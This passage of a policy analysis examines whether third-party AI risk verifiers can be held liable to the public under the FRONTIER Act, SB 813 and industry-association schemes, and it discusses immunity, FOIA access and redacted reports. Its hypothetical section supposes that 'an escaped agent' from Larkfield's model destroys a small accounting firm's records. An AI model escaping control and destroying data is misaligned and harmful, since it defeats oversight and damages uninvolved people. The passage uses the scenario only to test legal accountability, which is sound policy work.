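Whether a verifier is accountable to people other than its client depends on three legal conditions. The law must give the verifier a duty, such as following up warning signs. The duty must protect the people who were hurt as well as the client, and those people must be able to claim damages when the verifier breaches that duty.

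The FRONTIER Act would plausibly meet the first two conditions, because it requires verifiers to assess and report risks to the public. But its immunity for verifiers would block most claims after a catastrophe, including claims over carelessness like that found in Paris. A victim alleging wilful misconduct also couldn't demand the verifier's internal documents until the verifier had been given a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. Because the victim couldn't get the documents through FOIA either, they might have little more than a redacted report to support their claim of wilful misconduct.

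Fathom's Andrew Freedman says the market will consist of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under this bill, they would be accountable mainly to the Under Secretary, through their licences, and hardly at all to people injured in a catastrophe. Congress could protect verifiers from ruinous claims by capping damages for negligence instead of ruling them out, and could require verifiers to carry insurance up to the cap.

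SB 813 gives verifiers no such immunity, so ordinary law would apply to them, as it would to an industry association. A victim would probably struggle to show that the association owed the public any duty, especially if it had promised only to advise its members. The victim might still obtain the association's reports through the court, and that possibility could worry employees more than FOIA did.

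### Larkfield and the stranger's computer

Suppose that Larkfield releases its model without repairing the network, and an escaped agent destroys the records of a small accounting firm.

If an industry association had inspected Larkfield, the firm might never learn that reviewers had warned Larkfield. It could sue, but would have to discover the warning during the lawsuit. The firm would be in a similar position under SB 813, unless Larkfield had chosen to publish an audit.

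If Larkfield were very large, its verifier under the FRONTIER Act might have sent the government a supplemental report about the fault weeks earlier. The firm couldn't get that report through FOIA, and it isn't clear that Larkfield would have to publish it. The next regular report should mention the fault, but that report might be six months away, and Larkfield could redact the details.

The firm could try to sue the verifier for carelessness. The bill's immunity covers only losses from a catastrophic risk, and one firm's lost records fall far below that threshold. A careless verifier could therefore be liable for a minor accident but not for a catastrophic one.
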